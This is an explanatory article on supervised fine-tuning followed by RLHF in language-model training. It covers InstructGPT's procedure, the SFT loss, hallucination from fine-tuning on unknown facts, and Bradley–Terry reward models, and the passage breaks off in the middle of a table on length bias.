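# Supervised fine-tuning followed by human comparisons in the training of language models

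## The two stages and where they came from

Supervised fine-tuning followed by training on human comparisons is the usual way to turn a language model that continues text into an assistant that answers requests. The model first learns to imitate example answers. People then judge which of two answers to the same prompt is better, and further training makes the model more likely to give the kind of answer they prefer. OpenAI established this method in January 2022 with InstructGPT, a family of models built on GPT-3, and used nearly the same methods for ChatGPT later that year.

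### What a base model does with an instruction

The process starts with a base model, a language model that has only been trained to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) in large amounts of text. For any text it receives, called the prompt, the model assigns a probability to every possible next token. A program picks one, appends it to the text and repeats. The result is a plausible continuation of the prompt, which may not be an answer.

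Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) shows the difference between a base model and an assistant using an unfinished sentence about who was president of the United States in 2006. Llama 3.1 405B, a base model from Meta, completes it with George W. Bush, then continues with text about the governor of Florida, a senator from Arizona, an executive order and the day of the week on which 2009 began. Tülu 3 405B, an assistant that the Allen Institute for AI trained from that base model, gives only Bush's name and the dates of his two terms.

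The gap is wider when the prompt is an instruction. In an example from OpenAI's *Aligning language models to follow instructions* (2022), GPT-3 was given the prompt "Explain the moon landing to a 6 year old in a few sentences." It produced four more instructions of the same sort, about gravity, relativity, the big bang and evolution. Jan Leike, then head of alignment research at OpenAI, explained in Axios' *An AI to follow instructions* (2022) that the model is predicting a pattern, as "if this was text on a random webpage." A webpage with one such instruction may well be a list of exercises, in which case another exercise is a good prediction, though useless as an answer.

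A base model may fail to answer a question even when it has the knowledge to do so. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, the InstructGPT paper, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) asked GPT-3 what a list in a piece of code was for, and it replied with four multiple-choice options and selected none. They chose that prompt to illustrate the problem, and they report that GPT-3 does answer it about half the time. Careful prompting also helps. Two of the researchers each spent an hour looking for an opening text to put GPT-3 into an instruction-following mode, and the team used the best one as a baseline. OpenAI described its further training as a way to unlock abilities that GPT-3 already had but that were difficult to bring out with prompts alone.

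GPT-3 is an old example, and Lambert notes in *Lecture 1* of the course that accompanies his book that base models are becoming more flexible as developers improve their training data. But predicting the next token of a web page is still a different task from doing what a user wants, and a model that predicts well may still fail to do what the user wants.

### One prompt through both stages

The supervised stage uses demonstrations, which are prompts paired with example answers. For the moon-landing prompt, an annotator (a person paid to write answers or judge them) might write three short sentences about astronauts, a rocket and footprints in the dust. Supervised fine-tuning, or SFT, adjusts the base model so that it gives this answer, token by token, a higher probability after the prompt. The training method is still next-token prediction, and only the data have changed. After thousands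 of demonstrations on many subjects, the resulting SFT model is likely to follow a request with an answer, and it will usually do so even for prompts that appeared in no demonstration.

The SFT model will not always answer prompts well. Because a program samples the tokens, the model can give many different answers to the moon-landing prompt. One may be clear and friendly, another may use the term "lunar module", and a third may be correct but five times as long. A comparison is a judgement that one of two such answers is better. The annotator only has to recognise a good explanation for children, not be able to write one.

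Each comparison covers only two answers, so developers train a reward model to extend the judgements to answers that nobody has compared. The model takes a prompt and an answer and returns a score. Training pushes the preferred answer's score above the other's, so that the gap between two scores predicts how likely a person is to prefer the first answer. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, likened the scores to Elo ratings in chess, where the difference between two players' ratings gives the chance that one beats the other.

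Reinforcement learning, which is training by trial and reward, then uses the scores. The language model being trained is now called the policy, meaning a probability distribution over answers for each prompt. It starts as a copy of the SFT model. The policy generates an answer to the moon-landing prompt, the reward model scores it without a person having to read it, and an algorithm called proximal policy optimization (PPO) makes high-scoring answers more likely and low-scoring ones less likely. When the reward model is trained on human comparisons, the procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

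The reward model only approximates the annotators' judgement, and it learned from a limited range of answers, so a policy trained only to maximize its score can drift into text that scores well but reads badly. Developers therefore add a KL penalty, which reduces the reward as the policy's answer probabilities move away from those of the SFT model. KL stands for Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. For a single answer, the penalty is a constant β times the logarithm of the policy's probability for that answer divided by the SFT model's. Suppose the SFT model gives some moon-landing answer a probability of one in a million and the policy has raised it to one in ten thousand. The ratio is 100 and its natural logarithm is about 4.6, so the penalty subtracts about 4.6β from the answer's reward. A large β keeps the policy near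 its starting point, while a small one lets it move further to raise the score. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020) gives two reasons for the penalty: it discourages the policy from collapsing onto one kind of answer, and it keeps the answers close to those on which the reward model was trained.

InstructGPT, which had been through both stages, was given a prompt to explain the moon landing to a six-year-old. It generated an answer in which people went to the moon, took pictures and "sent them back to the earth so we could all see them."

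### InstructGPT's three steps

Ouyang and colleagues hired about 40 contractors through Upwork, a freelancing site, and Scale AI, a data-labelling company. A screening test measured, among other things, how closely candidates agreed with the researchers' rankings and how well they wrote answers to sensitive prompts. The researchers kept the team small so that they could communicate closely with its members. They acknowledge that the procedure therefore fits the model to the preferences of a specific group of people, mostly the contractors and the researchers who instructed them, and not to human values at large.

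Customers seldom sent plain instructions to the ordinary GPT-3, presumably because it handled them badly, so the contractors wrote the first prompts themselves. Some were arbitrary tasks, some were instructions with several worked examples, and some were based on uses that people had described when applying for access to OpenAI's models. OpenAI trained an early model on demonstrations alone, released it in January 2021 on a web page for trying out its models, and gathered the instructions customers typed in. The final training data mix prompts from the two sources in very different proportions.

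| Step | Training prompts | Written by contractors | From customers | What people added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Supervised fine-tuning | 12,725 | 11,295 | 1,430 | A written answer |
| 2. Reward model | 33,207 | 6,623 | 26,584 | A ranking of 4 to 9 answers |
| 3. Reinforcement learning | 31,144 | 0 | 31,144 | Nothing |

In the first step, the researchers fine-tuned GPT-3 on the demonstrations. The figure of roughly 13,000 somewhat overstates their variety, because when a contractor wrote one instruction with several examples, the researchers made several data points from it by sampling different sets of those examples. Most of the answers were also short, with an average of 38 tokens for contractors' prompts and 88 for customers' prompts.

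In the second step, annotators ranked several answers to each prompt instead of comparing just two, to save time. Ranking four answers gives six pairwise comparisons and ranking nine gives 36, so there were about ten times as many ranked pairs as the 33,000 prompts. The reward model was an SFT model whose final layer, which normally produces token probabilities, was replaced with one that outputs a single score.

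For the third step, the researchers ran PPO from the SFT model on 31,000 unlabelled customer prompts. In each trial the model gave one answer and received one score, with a KL penalty for moving away from the SFT model. The version called InstructGPT also trained on some of GPT-3's original text during this step, to limit the damage to its other abilities. Annotators preferred its output to GPT-3's by a wide margin.

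Steps two and three can be repeated by collecting new comparisons of the latest policy's answers, training a new reward model on them and doing more reinforcement learning. Ouyang and colleagues did a little of this, but most of their comparisons were between answers from models that had received only supervised training.

The three steps usually count as two stages because they are grouped by the kind of human data they use. The first step uses demonstrations, and the second and third use comparisons. The third step adds no new human judgements. It uses the reward model to apply the judgements from the second step to prompts that nobody labelled. Lambert also introduces the last two steps as a pair that "work together" to improve the answers. The grouping still works for direct preference optimization (DPO), a 2023 method that removes a step by training the policy on comparisons without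 a separate reward model, because the comparison stage remains.

### From simulated robots to general instructions

Learning from human judgements of behaviour predates these language models. Lambert traces it to TAMER, a 2008 system in which people scored an agent's actions one after another. The direct ancestor of RLHF is the 2017 work of Christiano and colleagues on simulated robots and Atari games. Contractors watched pairs of clips, each a second or two long, and picked the better one, typically in three to five seconds. A reward model learned from their choices while a policy trained against it. About an hour of this feedback was enough to teach a simulated robot to do a backflip, a movement that is hard to specify with a reward formula.

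The researchers wanted a method for tasks where people can recognise good performance but cannot necessarily demonstrate it. They asked for comparisons instead of numerical scores because people found comparisons easier to give in some domains, and comparisons were equally useful for learning what people wanted.

Ibarz, Leike and colleagues (2018) added demonstrations the following year in *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari*. Their agent imitated human play before any comparisons began, because an agent that starts by acting at random rarely does much worth judging. The first published version of AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, had already used imitation of human games followed by reinforcement learning, but its reward was simply winning. Ibarz and colleagues instead derived the reward from people's judgements, so this form of the two-stage order existed before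 anyone applied it to assistants.

When researchers moved to language, they dropped the first stage for a while. In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019) trained GPT-2 to continue passages in a cheerful or vividly descriptive style and to summarize articles. They were among the first to train a pretrained language model from human preferences; Böhm and colleagues worked on summaries at the same time. For summarization, reinforcement learning started straight from the pretrained model, and the KL penalty kept the policy close to that model. For the style tasks, they first trained the model further on books, which taught it about fiction in general but contained no demonstrations of the target style. The style tasks needed only 5,000 human judgements, while summarization took 60,000. The summarization models mostly learned to copy whole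 sentences from the source, perhaps because some annotators checked for copying as a quick test of accuracy.

Stiennon and colleagues restored the supervised stage in 2020. They fine-tuned models on summaries that Reddit users had written of their own posts. They then collected about 65,000 comparisons, fitted a reward model and ran PPO, with the KL penalty now measured from the supervised model. They also trained their annotators more closely, because the 2019 team had found that annotators and researchers meant different things by a good summary. Their procedure had every part of the one InstructGPT later used, but they applied it only to summarization.

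In 2022, Ouyang and colleagues widened the range of tasks. Their prompts were customers' requests. Nearly half were requests to write new text, and the rest included factual questions, brainstorming, chat, rewriting and summaries. When OpenAI announced ChatGPT later that year, it said it had used the same methods, with slight differences in how it collected the data.

Supervised fine-tuning still comes before preference training in 2026, including in the recent recipes that Lambert describes. AI feedback and verifiable rewards have partly replaced human comparisons. In AI feedback, a language model makes the comparisons. Verifiable rewards come from automatic checks, such as whether a final answer is correct or code passes a test.

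## The supervised stage: learning to imitate demonstrations

To train on a demonstration, developers turn it into one sequence of tokens, with special markers where the user's message and the assistant's answer begin and end. As in pretraining, the loss is high when the model gives the tokens low probabilities, and training adjusts the weights to reduce the loss.

### The loss and one update

For a prompt x and a demonstrated answer with tokens y₁, y₂ and so on, the loss is

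L = −Σₜ log p(yₜ | x, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁)

The sum covers only the answer. Developers usually mask the prompt, so the model still reads its tokens but they add nothing to the loss. The model therefore learns "how to respond, not how to ask", as Lambert puts it in *Lecture 2* of his course. In a conversation with several turns, developers can include every assistant answer in the loss or only the last.

Suppose the prompt is "Describe the moon in three words", the demonstration is "Cold grey rock", and each word is one token. The model gives "Cold" a probability of 0.5, "grey" 0.2 after "Cold", and "rock" 0.8 after "Cold grey". The loss is the sum of the negative natural logarithms of these probabilities, which are about 0.69, 1.61 and 0.22, so it is about 2.53. This equals the negative logarithm of the probability of the whole answer, which is 0.5 × 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.08.

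The model computes a raw score, called a logit, for every possible token, then converts these scores to probabilities. A step of gradient descent raises the correct token's logit in proportion to one minus its probability, and lowers every other token's logit in proportion to that token's probability. The logits of "Cold", "grey" and "rock" therefore rise in the ratio 0.5 to 0.8 to 0.2. The table shows the effect of a step of size 0.5 applied directly to the logits, assuming that one other token has all the remaining probability at each position.

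| Token | Probability before | Loss before | Probability after | Loss after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cold | 0.50 | 0.69 | 0.62 | 0.47 |
| grey | 0.20 | 1.61 | 0.36 | 1.03 |
| rock | 0.80 | 0.22 | 0.83 | 0.19 |
| Whole answer | 0.08 | 2.53 | 0.18 | 1.69 |

Training changes the model's weights, which it uses for every prompt, so an update on one demonstration also shifts the answers to other prompts. As a result, several thousand demonstrations can train a model to answer requests that were not in its training data, but they can also damage something it had already learned.

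Li and Liu (2026), in *On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training*, note that minimizing the average loss over all the demonstrations is equivalent to minimizing the KL divergence between the distribution of demonstrated answers and the model's own. The ideal SFT model would therefore give each answer exactly as often as the demonstrators do.

### How long to train, and on what

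A model can easily overfit demonstrations because they are a narrower set of text than the web. The typical settings Lambert gives account for this with a lower learning rate than in pretraining (about 1 × 10⁻⁵, compared with 3 × 10⁻⁴) and smaller batches (about 256 sequences, compared with 1,024 to 2,048).

Ouyang and colleagues trained InstructGPT's SFT models for 16 epochs, or passes through the data, even though the loss on held-out demonstrations got worse after the first. A rising validation loss is the usual sign of overfitting and the usual reason to stop, but they continued because both the reward model's scores and human ratings kept improving. They also used the reward model's score rather than the loss to choose the final SFT model. The measures probably disagreed because validation loss depends on the probability the model assigns to one particular wording. If training concentrates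 probability on the model's own phrasing, the loss rises sharply when the held-out answer uses different words, even if the answers the model generates have become better.

They also found that the choice of tasks mattered more than the number of examples. They fine-tuned GPT-3 on about a million examples from each of FLAN and T0, two collections of standard language-processing tasks rewritten as instructions. On customers' prompts, both models did slightly worse than the SFT model trained on roughly 13,000 demonstrations. Both collections consisted largely of tasks that are easy to score automatically, such as classification and question answering. Those tasks made up only about 18% of what customers asked for.

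Lambert likewise advises choosing prompts that match the intended use. He says a specialized model needs 1,000 to 10,000 good examples and a general one needs about a million prompts, with diminishing returns after that.

### Three weaknesses of imitation

Stiennon and colleagues gave three reasons why a model that minimizes this loss may still write poor answers.

The loss does not distinguish serious errors from trivial ones. In the moon example, the second token contributes 1.61 because "grey" has a probability of 0.2. The loss would be the same whether the other 0.8 were on "dusty", which would make a good answer, or on "green", which would make a false one. Over many demonstrations, true statements should recur more often than false ones, but no single update depends on how much an error matters to the reader.

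The loss also rewards the model for reproducing poor demonstrations. If a tenth of the demonstrators ramble, the model gets the lowest loss by rambling a tenth of the time. For example, annotators gave the top overall mark to 23% of the summaries that Reddit users wrote of their own posts, and to 20% of the summaries by a model trained to imitate them. Developers can avoid some of the bad answers by sampling only the most probable tokens, but methods that search for high-probability text can produce repetition.

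The third weakness, often called exposure bias, is that the model doesn't practice continuing from its own mistakes during training. The text before each token always comes from the demonstration, even if the model would have written something else. When the model generates an answer, it continues its own text, which may be unlike anything in the demonstrations after an odd or mistaken word. Suppose a model goes wrong with probability 0.001 at each token and writes 100 tokens. If it recovers immediately from every mistake, it will write 0.1 wrong tokens on average. If every token after the first mistake is also wrong, the average is about 5. In this worst case, the number of errors grows with the square of the answer's length. Language models seldom do this badly because they can often recover, but the demonstrations don't show them how to.

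### Demonstrations of facts the model does not know

An annotator writing a demonstration about a little-known chemist may look up her birthplace and include it. If the base model never learned this fact, fine-tuning still trains it to name the town. The model might simply memorize the town, or it might learn to answer questions about obscure people with specific, confident claims. Leo Gao in 2021 and John Schulman in 2023 were among the researchers who suggested that fine-tuning could teach models to invent facts in this way.

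In *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024) ran a controlled test on PaLM 2-S, a mid-sized Google base model. They used questions with one-fact answers, such as where a place is. They asked the model each question with ten different sets of worked examples, and for each set collected its most probable answer and 16 random samples. They classed a fact as unknown if all 170 answers were wrong. They then fine-tuned the model on data sets of the same size but with different shares of unknown facts, and tested it on other questions.

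The model learned the unknown facts much more slowly than the known ones. When the researchers stopped training at the best validation score, after five to ten epochs, it had learned few of them, and removing them from the data made almost no difference. After 50 epochs it had learned them all, and its accuracy on other questions had fallen. The results roughly fit a straight line:

accuracy (%) = 36.9 + 7.3 × (known facts learned) − 8.3 × (unknown facts learned)

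Here both quantities are fractions of the whole data set. If half the data are unknown, learning that half should lower accuracy by about 4.2 percentage points, and accuracy did fall from 43.0% at the early stop to 38.8% after 50 epochs. Much of the loss was on facts the model had known well. When it trained only on unknown facts, its accuracy on questions it had originally always answered correctly fell from 95.6% at the early stop to 55.8% at the end.

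This suggests stopping training early or replacing the unknown answers with "I don't know", besides filtering out the unknown facts. With those replacements, the model answered only 56% to 59% of the test questions, but it got 61.8% of those right however long it trained. InstructGPT's 16 epochs are past the point where accuracy peaked in this experiment, but the two set-ups differ too much to assume the same peak for InstructGPT. The experiment also used only one model and very short answers.

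Early stopping may not be enough. Dang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs*, invented people with four attributes each, such as a university and a year of birth. They taught a model some of these facts by further pretraining, so they could be sure which ones it knew, and then fine-tuned it for only three epochs. When every training example about one attribute was unknown, accuracy on known facts of that type fell by more than half, even though all the examples about the other attributes were known. The damage was smaller if some known examples of the same type remained. A small batch of demonstrations on an entirely unfamiliar subject may therefore do more harm than its share of the data suggests. Adding a small amount of known material at the end of training repaired much of the damage.

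#### Learned guessing or interference

Researchers disagree about why this happens. Kang, Wallace and colleagues (2024), in *Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate*, found evidence for learned guessing. They fine-tuned Llama 2 7B on multiple-choice questions in which the correct answer to every unfamiliar question was B or C. On unfamiliar test questions, the model's predictions drifted towards an even split between B and C. In another experiment, they labelled unfamiliar trivia questions "I don't know", and the model learned to give this answer more often as questions became less familiar. When they assigned the same number of "I don't know" labels at random, the model gave this answer equally often for familiar and unfamiliar questions. Models seem to respond to unfamiliar questions with the kind of answer that unfamiliar questions had in the fine-tuning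 data.

In *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*, Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026) argue that fine-tuning encourages hallucinations mainly because similar facts interfere with each other. They first reproduced the 2024 result on Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3.1 models. In the smallest model, accuracy on known facts outside the training data peaked at 93%, then fell by about 15 points as the model learned new facts. When the training data contained only known facts, accuracy stayed at about 96%.

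They then taught the model made-up places, each assigned to a real country. Some had plausible names, such as "Bergadena", and others had random identifiers, such as "Loc_fcfb46ee". Learning a million facts with plausible names lowered the model's accuracy on real places by 39 points. Random identifiers never lowered it by more than 4 points, although the model learned those facts equally well. Names of intermediate plausibility caused a drop between the two. On this account, learning that Bergadena is in Greece also makes the model more likely to place Milan in Greece, because it represents the two names in similar ways.

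Kaplan and colleagues think learned guessing alone does not easily explain this, since the model saw equally many unknown facts in both cases. But a habit of guessing learned on random identifiers might also fail to carry over to ordinary names. The two groups also measured different things. Kaplan and colleagues counted errors on questions the model used to answer correctly, while Kang and colleagues looked mainly at questions it could never answer. Both mechanisms could well contribute to the errors.

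The interference account leads to a useful remedy. Kaplan and colleagues saved a copy of the model after one epoch on known facts, then penalized the model for moving away from that copy's token probabilities, much like the KL penalty in RLHF. The model still learned the new facts, but the loss of old ones shrank from about 15 points to 2. When new facts are not needed, training only the model's attention layers, which move information between tokens, also protected old facts.

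#### Tests on ordinary demonstrations

The effect is smaller with more realistic data. Kaplan and colleagues fine-tuned the small Qwen model on 15,000 examples from Alpaca, a public set of instructions and answers. Accuracy on held-out facts fell 7.4 points from its peak but ended only 2.6 points below the base model's. With the penalty, it ended 3.1 points above the base model's, and the model followed instructions at least as well.

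*Stick to What You Know* (Becker, Kemmler and colleagues, 2026) used longer answers from Open Assistant, a set of conversations written by volunteers. The researchers split each answer into separate claims and tested whether the base model, Qwen 3 4B, could recall each claim by asking it several questions. About 79% of the factual claims passed. They then built three training sets with the same prompts and the same number of refusals, but with different shares of claims that had passed, and asked the resulting models for biographies of 500 people.

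| Known claims in training | Refusals | Correct claims | Share of claims correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 214 | 2,679 | 51.8% |
| 50% | 13 | 4,268 | 39.5% |
| 0% | 4 | 3,680 | 39.1% |

Training only on known claims made the answers more accurate, but largely because the model refused to write about people it knew little about. It also gave fewer correct facts in total. The popular factuality score that the researchers report exaggerates the gain because it counts a refusal as fully correct. Moving from half known claims to none made almost no difference, so the linear relationship from the 2024 experiment does not hold here. The jump in refusals still fits Kang and colleagues' finding. All three training sets contained 302 refusals, but only the known-claims set had no answers full of claims the model could not recall.

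In the same study, a model trained on rewritten demonstrations of this kind also refused 30 of 541 instruction-following prompts, most of them requests for creative writing. Filtering facts therefore improves accuracy but makes the model somewhat less helpful.

### Does the supervised stage teach only style?

If fine-tuning is a poor way to add facts, it may add little of substance at all. Zhou and colleagues proposed this in 2023 with LIMA, a competitive assistant made by fine-tuning a base model on only 1,000 carefully chosen examples. Their superficial alignment hypothesis is that a model learns almost all its knowledge and abilities in pretraining, and that alignment teaches it which "subdistribution of formats" to use with people. Meta also preferred a small set of good demonstrations for Llama 2.

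Some later evidence supports them. Lin and colleagues (2024) found that fine-tuning mostly changes the probabilities of stylistic tokens, according to the summary in *A Layer-wise Analysis of Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026). They also got a base model to follow instructions using a well-designed prompt, without further training. In Gekhman and colleagues' experiment, the model learned unknown facts slowly, which is also consistent with this view.

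But that experiment also showed that the choice of facts matters when the format stays the same. Training on facts that the model sometimes got right gave 43.6% accuracy, against 40.5% for facts it always got right. The gain came mainly on other facts that the model sometimes got right, so fine-tuning had improved its recall as well as its style. In *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis*, Raghavendra, Nath and Hendryx (2024) fine-tuned Llama and Mistral models on growing numbers of examples. Performance in mathematics, coding and other tasks kept rising as a power law, whereas it would be expected to level off early if a thousand examples were enough. The researchers call the hypothesis an over-simplification at best.

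Part of the dispute is about what "superficial" means. *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues, 2026) proposes measuring superficiality by the length of the shortest program that brings a given model to a given score on a task. The program can contain a prompt, compressed training examples or a small set of extra weights. If a short program is enough, most of what the task requires must already be in the model.

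On a test of school mathematics, the base models scored between 2.6% and 29.6%. A program of 4,358 bits, or about 545 bytes, raised the score of the largest, Olmo 3 32B, to 72.2%. A program of about 150 kilobytes raised it to 78.4%, and much longer programs hardly improved on that. Instruction following required more information, with the best scores taking a little over a megabyte, but this is still far less than the terabytes of text used in pretraining.

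These results are strong evidence that the abilities come mostly from pretraining. They are weaker evidence that fine-tuning teaches only style, because a short program can change more than style. A few hundred bytes can raise a model's mathematics score from under 30% to 72%, which is a large practical difference whether or not the model already had the underlying ability. The measure is also consistent with Raghavendra and colleagues' result, since the last few points on a task may need far more information than the first fifty.

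How much the supervised stage can add also depends on who or what wrote the demonstrations. Li and Liu point out that the loss is the same whether an annotator, a search procedure or a stronger model produced the answers, and that answers from a search procedure or a stronger model can teach behaviour that the base model would rarely or never produce. Developers have recently used far more data than LIMA's thousand examples. The Allen Institute for AI trained Tülu 3 on about 300 million tokens of demonstrations. About a year later, it trained the reasoning version of Olmo 3 on about 20 billion tokens of demonstrations, which included long worked solutions.

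## Collecting comparisons and fitting a reward model

In the comparison stage, developers usually turn annotators' judgements into scores by fitting a reward model.

### From sampled answers to recorded judgements

The SFT model can supply all the answers, but developers often add some from other sources to widen the range of quality. In their 2020 study of summarization, Stiennon and colleagues used summaries from the current policy, the supervised model, the Reddit users who had written the posts, and various baselines. They chose the mixture by what seemed best at the time, without a systematic plan.

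Their annotators first read each summary without the post and wrote down what they understood from it. This revealed ambiguities that a reader who already knew the story might have missed. The annotators then compared the two summaries, marking on a nine-point scale how confident they were that one was better. To check whether the annotators' standards were drifting, the researchers included in most batches some pairs that matched a supervised model's summary with the Reddit user's own. The rate at which annotators preferred one over the other stayed about constant.

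For InstructGPT, annotators first graded each answer separately from 1 to 7 and ticked boxes for problems such as ignoring the instruction or giving harmful advice. They then ranked all the answers to the prompt. Ouyang and colleagues encouraged them to record ties between answers of similar quality, but dropped the tied pairs when training the reward model.

Developers often don't use the strength of a preference when training a reward model. Stiennon and colleagues trained theirs only on which summary won, regardless of how confident the annotator was. They found that low-confidence judgements were less useful than confident ones, but that including them was still better than leaving them out.

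Annotators' judgements also depend on what researchers tell them to value. OpenAI's annotators put helpfulness first when they labelled InstructGPT's training data, but put truthfulness and harmlessness first when they evaluated the finished models. The reward model therefore learned from different priorities than the ones OpenAI used to judge the result.

### Why annotators compare answers

Developers could also have annotators grade answers and train a reward model to predict the grades, but people use scales differently. One annotator may rarely give more than 5 out of 7, while another gives 6 to anything acceptable. Their grades would disagree even if they ranked every pair of answers the same way. Grades also tend to bunch together, so three decent answers may all get a 6 even though the annotator could easily say which is best. Stiennon and colleagues cite a 2019 study of dialogue evaluation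 by Li, Weston and Roller in support of comparisons.

The drawback of a comparison is that it doesn't record whether either answer is good. If both answers about the moon landing give the wrong year, one is still marked as better.

### The Bradley–Terry model

To turn wins and losses into scores, developers use a model that Bradley and Terry published in 1952. If answers A and B to the same prompt have scores r_A and r_B, the probability that an annotator prefers A is

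P(A preferred to B) = exp(r_A) / (exp(r_A) + exp(r_B)) = σ(r_A − r_B)

Here σ is the logistic function, σ(z) = 1 / (1 + exp(−z)), which turns any number into a probability. The difference between the scores is the logarithm of the odds that A wins.

Training minimizes the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the annotator's actual choice. With r_w as the winner's score and r_l as the loser's, the loss for one comparison is

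loss = −log σ(r_w − r_l)

Suppose the reward model gives A a score of 2 and B a score of 1. It predicts that an annotator will prefer A with probability σ(1), or about 0.73. The loss is 0.31 if the annotator prefers A and 1.31 if the annotator prefers B. The table gives these figures for other differences in score.

| Score of A minus score of B | Predicted chance that A wins | Loss if the annotator picks A | Loss if the annotator picks B |
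|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| 1 | 0.73 | 0.31 | 1.31 |
| 2 | 0.88 | 0.13 | 2.13 |
| 4 | 0.98 | 0.02 | 4.02 |

A training step raises the winner's score and lowers the loser's, in proportion to the probability the model had assigned to the opposite result. In the example, this probability is 0.27 if the annotator picks A and 0.73 if the annotator picks B, so less likely judgements change the model more.

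Disagreement between annotators also determines how large the gap between two scores should be. If 73 out of 100 people prefer A, the average loss is lowest, at 0.58, when the gap is about 1. It rises to 0.69 if the scores are equal and to 0.67 if the gap is 2. A reward model that fits its data well should therefore give nearly equal scores to answers that divide people evenly.

Some developers use the recorded strength of preference by subtracting a margin from the score gap in the loss. If the margin for "significantly better" is 1, a score gap of 1 gives a loss of 0.69 instead of 0.31, and training keeps pushing the scores apart.

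The model assumes that one number can summarize an answer's quality. If A scores 1 point higher than B and B scores 1 point higher than C, then A must score 2 points higher than C and should win 88% of comparisons with it. No set of scores can represent a group in which most people prefer A to B, most prefer B to C, and most prefer C to A. The scores also cannot distinguish an indifferent group from one split evenly between people who strongly prefer A and people who strongly prefer B.

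#### Why only differences matter

Scores of 102 and 101 give the same predictions as scores of 2 and 1. Because annotators only compare answers to the same prompt, adding a different constant to the scores for each prompt wouldn't change the reward model's loss either. Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) note in *Reward Bias Substitution* that comparisons identify the reward only up to such a shift. So if an explanation of the moon landing scores 3 and a poem scores 1, that doesn't show that the explanation is better.

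Adding the same constant to the scores of all answers to a prompt does no harm in principle, because the policy only chooses among answers to that prompt. For convenience, Ouyang and colleagues shifted all the scores so that the annotators' demonstrations averaged 0. The size of the gaps between scores does matter, because doubling every score has the same effect on later training as halving β, the strength of the KL penalty.

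### Fitting the model

Developers usually build the reward model from a copy of the SFT model. The copy can already process requests and answers in the right format, so it only has to learn from the comparisons which answers people prefer. It also starts with much the same knowledge as the policy. A reward model with less knowledge might give high scores to invented facts because it couldn't detect that they were false.

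The SFT model is a convenient starting point for the reward model, but other models can work. Although Ouyang and colleagues describe their reward model as starting from the SFT model, the final version started from a GPT-3 model fine-tuned on public language tasks, "mostly for historical reasons". Starting from plain GPT-3 or the SFT model gave similar results. They used a 6-billion-parameter reward model for policies of all sizes up to 175 billion parameters, because larger reward models were less stable in training and needed much more computing power.

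#### Why pairs from one prompt share a batch

A ranking of K answers gives K(K − 1)/2 pairs, so each of InstructGPT's rankings of four to nine answers gave 6 to 36 pairs. These pairs are far from independent. If A is ranked above B and B above C, then A must be above C, so comparing A with C adds no information. A ranking of nine answers without ties carries at most about 18.5 bits of information, roughly half as much as 36 separate yes-or-no judgements could.

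At first the researchers shuffled all the pairs into one data set, and the reward model overfitted in a single pass. When a prompt has nine answers, each answer appears in eight pairs, so the model could be trained on the same text in eight separate updates and begin to memorize it. The researchers fixed this by putting all the pairs from a prompt into the same batch and averaging their losses, so that each answer contributed to only one update. Averaging also stops a prompt with nine answers from counting six times as much as one with four. This method takes less computation too, because the model processes each answer once and its score is reused in every pair. The researchers still trained for only one epoch, because further passes quickly raised the validation loss.

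### Agreement and accuracy

Two people who judge the same pair often disagree. InstructGPT's annotators agreed 72.6% of the time, where random choices would give 50%. In the summarization study, annotators agreed 72% of the time, and the researchers agreed only 73% of the time on one set of summaries. The researchers' agreement ranged from about 65% on the hardest pairs to 80% on the easiest, and reached about 95% on pairs they had discussed. Some of the disagreement probably came from details that one person had missed, though discussion can also make people conform.

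Asking several people about each pair gives a more reliable label. When Stiennon and colleagues took the most common of three judgements, annotators' agreement with the researchers rose from 72% to 77%. They still collected only one judgement for most pairs so that they could cover more pairs.

High agreement among annotators is a sign of good data only if there is one standard to agree on. Coyne (2026), in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, distinguishes three roles for annotators: extending the designers' judgements to new cases, providing evidence about facts or community opinion, and deciding with some authority as representatives of the public. Agreement suggests good data when annotators apply the designers' judgements or report facts. When they represent a divided population, disagreement is part of what the developers should measure, and a majority vote would hide it.

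A reward model's accuracy is the share of pairs in which it scores the annotator's chosen answer higher. Ouyang and colleagues divided their annotators into five groups, trained reward models on the judgements of four and tested them on the fifth. Accuracy was 69.6% for the held-out group and 72.4% for annotators whose judgements were in the training data. The reward models had thus learned mostly what the annotators had in common, although all the annotators had passed the same screening and received the same instructions.

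These accuracies are close to the rate at which annotators agreed with one another, but a reward model could exceed that rate. If annotators shared one standard and disagreed only through random mistakes, 73% agreement would mean that each of them matched the standard about 84% of the time. A perfect reward model would then predict their choices with about 84% accuracy.

Reward models become more accurate with more data and parameters, but the gains are slow. Stiennon and colleagues trained seven reward models, with 160 million to 13 billion parameters, on between 8,000 and 64,000 comparisons. Doubling the data raised accuracy by about 1.1 percentage points, and doubling the model's size raised it by about 1.8. At that rate, going from 8,000 comparisons to 64,000 adds only about 3.3 points.

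### The preference for length

Longer answers often contain more useful information, so people have a good reason to prefer them in many comparisons. But a reward model can learn to favor length itself. Stiennon and colleagues tested this by having annotators make small edits that improved a summary. Other people preferred the improved version 84.1% of the time overall, but only 76.4% of the time when the edit made the summary shorter. For the larger reward model, the figures were 82.8% and 62.6%, so its bias toward longer summaries was much stronger than theirs.

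Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *A Long Way to Go*, found something similar in three sets of comparisons. Longer answers won slightly more often than shorter ones in all three, but the scores of the resulting reward models correlated strongly with length. The researchers then balanced the training data so that the longer answer lost as often as it won.

| Source of the comparisons | Correlation of score with length | After balancing | Accuracy | After balancing |
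|---|---|---|---|---|
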